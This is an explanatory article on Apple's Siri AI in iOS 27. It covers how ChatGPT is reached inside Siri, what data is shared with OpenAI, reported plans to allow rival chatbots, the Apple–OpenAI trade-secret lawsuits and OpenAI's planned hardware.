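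The market research company YouGov measured satisfaction with the ten biggest AI assistants between 1 March and 31 July 2026. Claude came first with 56.2, followed by Gemini with 46.5 and ChatGPT with 46.0. Siri finished near the bottom, along with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The survey ended six weeks before Siri AI came out, so it measures the reputation Apple has to overcome. Snell and Heer both say that after years of learning what Siri couldn't do, they have trouble remembering to ask it.

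## What place do ChatGPT and other chatbots keep on the iPhone?

ChatGPT is still part of Siri, but Siri AI now answers general questions itself, so people who want ChatGPT have to ask for it. As of early December 2026, ChatGPT seems to be the only outside chatbot available in Siri. Claude, Google's Gemini assistant and the others remain ordinary apps.

### Asking ChatGPT inside Siri

Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to turn ChatGPT on in iOS 27. Mendes, in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*, and Biswas, in *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*, describe how to use it in the Siri app, based on test versions from June and August:

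1. In the Siri settings, the user taps "Set Up Extensions", selects ChatGPT and turns on "Use Extension". Signing in to a ChatGPT account is optional.
2. In the Siri app, the user holds a finger on the text field, taps "Ask" and chooses ChatGPT. On a Mac, they control-click the field.
3. The label in the field changes from "Ask Siri" to "Ask ChatGPT", and the next message goes to OpenAI.

Users can also simply tell Siri to ask ChatGPT something.

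Siri and ChatGPT have no access to each other's conversations with the user. If Siri finds a lease in the user's email, for example, the user has to attach it before ChatGPT can summarise it. This is inconvenient, but it means that switching to ChatGPT doesn't automatically send OpenAI what Siri found in the user's mail.

ChatGPT didn't stay selected in the test versions. Biswas found that the app went back to Siri whenever they started a new conversation, left one and returned, or reopened the app. Asking "Is it the Siri app?" also switched the app from ChatGPT to Siri. But when Biswas told Siri to switch to ChatGPT, it opened the separate ChatGPT app.

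Biswas also couldn't find these conversations in their ChatGPT history, even after signing in. Apple's guide and OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* both say users can save requests there by signing in. The missing history may have been a bug in the test version.

### What changed from the 2024 hand-off

The older arrangement still exists on devices that support Apple Intelligence but don't use Siri AI. The table compares the two.

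| | Without Siri AI | With Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings in ChatGPT | The user, or Siri by suggesting it | The user |
| Can Siri send requests without confirmation? | Yes, if the user changes a setting | No, the user must explicitly ask for ChatGPT |
| Asking about something through the camera | ChatGPT can answer | Siri has its own camera mode |
| Data sent to OpenAI | The request, attachments and limited technical details | The same |

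The technical details are the user's time zone, country, device type and language, and the feature they are using. The earlier limits on storing requests and training on them still apply to people who aren't signed in. If they continue a conversation in ChatGPT's own app or on its website, OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy applies, according to the company's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*.

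These protections are weaker than those of Private Cloud Compute, because users have to trust OpenAI to keep its promises.

The new arrangement gives users more control over when their data leaves Apple's systems, but it probably brings OpenAI fewer requests. Classic Siri suggested ChatGPT when it couldn't answer a question, while Siri AI apparently relies on users to remember that ChatGPT is available.

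### Can users choose Claude or Gemini instead?

Bloomberg has reported since March that Apple plans to let rival chatbots integrate with Siri, but Apple hasn't announced this. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) summarises the first report. Users would install a chatbot from the App Store and turn it on under "Extensions" in the settings. Bloomberg suggested that this would help Apple earn more from AI subscriptions sold through the App Store.

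In May, Bloomberg reported that the service a user chose would also work in Writing Tools and Image Playground, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026). Apple left the feature out of its June keynote. A few days later, Gurman reported that the first test version of iOS 27 included the underlying software but that Apple had switched it off. iTech Post's *Apple Siri AI Model Choices Could Arrive With iOS 27 Release* (2026) adds that Apple had built a settings panel and an App Store section for the feature, and had discussed access with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

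Similar evidence came in September, when MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) described code in iOS 27 and macOS 27 that would let Claude appear in Siri the way ChatGPT does. The code was in private frameworks, parts of the system that Apple doesn't offer to outside developers. It therefore shows only that Apple had prepared for the feature, although the headline makes it sound like something users could already do.

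| Service | Reported or found in code | Available inside Siri |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Apple announced it in 2024 | Yes |
| Claude | Apple tested it internally, and the code can list it | Apparently not |
| Google's Gemini assistant | Apple tested it internally | Apparently not |
| Copilot, Perplexity, Meta AI, Grok | iTech Post suggested that they might qualify | Apparently not |

In October, Apple's guide to iOS 27 listed only ChatGPT, and Apple doesn't seem to have added another service since. The iOS 27.3 test versions let more apps connect to Siri AI, but these connections let Siri use the apps' content and actions. They don't let another company's model answer in Siri's place.

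Gurman suggested several reasons for Apple's silence in June. Apple may have wanted attention on its own assistant, or worried about confusing people who had just heard about its partnership with Google. It was also in a dispute with OpenAI, and the feature would end OpenAI's exclusive place in Siri.

The EU may have been another reason. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* argues that Apple could hardly let other chatbots into Siri while telling regulators that giving chatbots access to the iPhone was dangerous. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the access would probably be very different. ChatGPT receives only what a user sends it, whereas the EU dispute is about assistants that could search messages and control apps.

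The Next Web also writes that the feature would reach more than 1.5 billion devices without users having to download separate apps. That doesn't fit the description Bloomberg found in Apple's internal software, which refers to AI features "from installed apps", so people would still have to install Claude or Gemini first.

### What a chatbot app can't do

Even if Apple opens Siri to more chatbots, they will probably have much less access to the phone than Siri AI does. The table compares Siri AI with a chatbot the user has installed.

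| | Siri AI | Chatbot app |
|---|---|---|
| Opening it | The side button in most countries, or by voice from any app | Usually by opening the app |
| Personal data | Searches messages, mail, photos and other content on the phone | Uses what the user shares or connects to it |
| The screen | Can read it when the user asks about it | Usually needs a screenshot or copied text |
| Other apps | Can act in apps that support it | Can't control them directly |
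| Research, programming and data analysis | Limited | Much stronger in the leading apps |
| Where it works | Recent Apple devices in supported languages and regions | Also on older iPhones, on the web and on other companies' devices |

For the potluck request, a Siri AI user can open the invitation and ask what to bring. ChatGPT may well suggest a better dish, but the user would have to copy the invitation into the app, along with any messages about what the other guests were making, and then save the recipe in Notes by hand.

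Siri's advantage grows as more apps connect to it. In July, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that a test version could already draw on information in other companies' apps.

ChatGPT and other chatbots have the advantage for longer work. The Next Web wrote in June that Siri AI couldn't handle advanced research, programming or data analysis. Biswas preferred the ChatGPT app for projects and for any conversation they might want to return to. The Siri app also works only on Apple's devices, which gives users who own a Windows PC or an Android phone another reason to keep a separate chatbot.

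### Does being preinstalled decide it?

PhoneArena argued in September that Siri AI comes on well over a billion iPhones, while Google and OpenAI have to win users one download at a time. In July, Viticci predicted in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* that Siri AI's chatbot abilities would seriously threaten OpenAI. The US ruling on Google's search agreements gives this view some support, because hardly anyone changed the default search engine even though they could.

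Siri AI requires at least an iPhone 15 Pro and a supported language, and it isn't available on iPhones in the EU or China. iPhone users without Siri AI need an app for a chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation.

Siri's history also weakens the argument. Siri had come with new iPhones for eleven years when ChatGPT came out, and people still downloaded ChatGPT because it could do things Siri couldn't. Preinstalling an assistant makes people more likely to try it, but they won't necessarily keep using it if they can download a better one for free. Many have also had years to get used to ChatGPT, and some have to remind themselves that Siri can now answer the same questions.

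Siri's access to the phone is a stronger advantage. OpenAI can improve its model and advertise its app, but it can't give itself permission to search someone's text messages on an iPhone. Only Apple can grant that access, though a regulator could require it to. A rival could also build similar access into a phone of its own, and Google already has this kind of access on Android.

Siri AI will therefore probably take over many quick questions and anything involving the user's messages or calendar. It is less likely to replace ChatGPT for people who use ChatGPT for hours of work, especially if they pay for a subscription and have a long history there.

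It is unclear whether people have used ChatGPT or the Gemini assistant less on their iPhones since September. Total user numbers wouldn't answer this question, because the apps are changing too. In November, for instance, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a new model for everyday conversation, according to MacRumors (2026).

The delay in the EU offers a way to separate the two effects. Researchers could compare iPhone owners in the United States, where Siri AI is available, with those in a country like Germany, where it isn't:

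effect of Siri AI ≈ change in ChatGPT use in the US − change in ChatGPT use in Germany

Suppose ChatGPT use rose by 4% in the US and 10% in Germany. A better ChatGPT model would affect use in both countries, so the difference of −6 percentage points would be an estimate of Siri AI's effect. The estimate would be rough because other things could have changed in only one country. Comparing only owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or newer would make it more precise.

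### OpenAI's complaint about the Siri deal

OpenAI expected the 2024 deal to bring in billions of dollars in subscriptions, according to The Next Web. OpenAI complained that Apple had made ChatGPT hard to find, because users had to ask for it by name and its answers appeared in small windows. By June 2026, OpenAI's lawyers were considering a notice accusing Apple of breaking the contract.

The complaint about names was overstated, since classic Siri also suggested ChatGPT. The complaint fits Siri AI better, because users now have to ask for ChatGPT.

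AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its disappointment in a court filing in September. The filing was part of a lawsuit by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which accuses Apple and OpenAI of using their deal to shut out other chatbots. OpenAI therefore had a reason to make the deal sound unimportant. If OpenAI's account is right, though, it is further evidence that a place on the iPhone isn't enough by itself. Apple also controls how easily people can find a service there.

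### The trade-secret lawsuits

In a separate dispute, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees in a federal court in California on 10 July 2026. According to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*, Apple's central allegation is that the defendants worked together to take its confidential information and speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware.

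The judge has been receptive to Apple so far. In October, he ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. He also said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, which would stop OpenAI from using the information.

OpenAI then offered not to use Apple's confidential information while the case continued. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) treats this as an apparent admission that OpenAI had the secrets. But a company can make such a promise to avoid a court order without admitting anything. Apple has since said that the court ordered OpenAI to stop using the information. The order protects Apple temporarily and is not a ruling that OpenAI stole anything.

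OpenAI makes similar accusations against Apple. *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports on both sides' claims. In October, OpenAI alleged that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about OpenAI's unreleased devices to personal accounts. Apple replied that it had looked for OpenAI's information and found none, and asked for details so it could keep searching.

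On 27 November, OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, pressuring suppliers not to work with OpenAI and using employment restrictions to keep engineers from joining OpenAI. *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026) reports an allegation that Apple demanded to know which of its suppliers' staff worked on OpenAI projects. Apple called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own lawsuit.

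Faisal gives July 2027 as the trial date. Neither company has proved its main accusations, and ChatGPT remains available in Siri while they fight in court.

### OpenAI's own devices

OpenAI said in January that it was "on track" to show its first device in the second half of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that the device was a screenless portable speaker. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s first gadget is a $300 doughnut-shaped speaker that moves* describes it as about the size of a hockey puck, with a planned release in 2027 and a price of $300 to $400. It would also have a camera and parts that move to make it seem alive, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026). OpenAI was still preparing the device in late November.

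A speaker would let people talk to ChatGPT at home without picking up their iPhone, but it wouldn't give ChatGPT access to the phone's messages and apps. MacRumors also reports that OpenAI is planning a smartphone, which could arrive as early as 2027. On its own phone, OpenAI could assign the side button to ChatGPT and let it access the user's messages and control other apps, but iPhone owners would have to switch phones to get these features.
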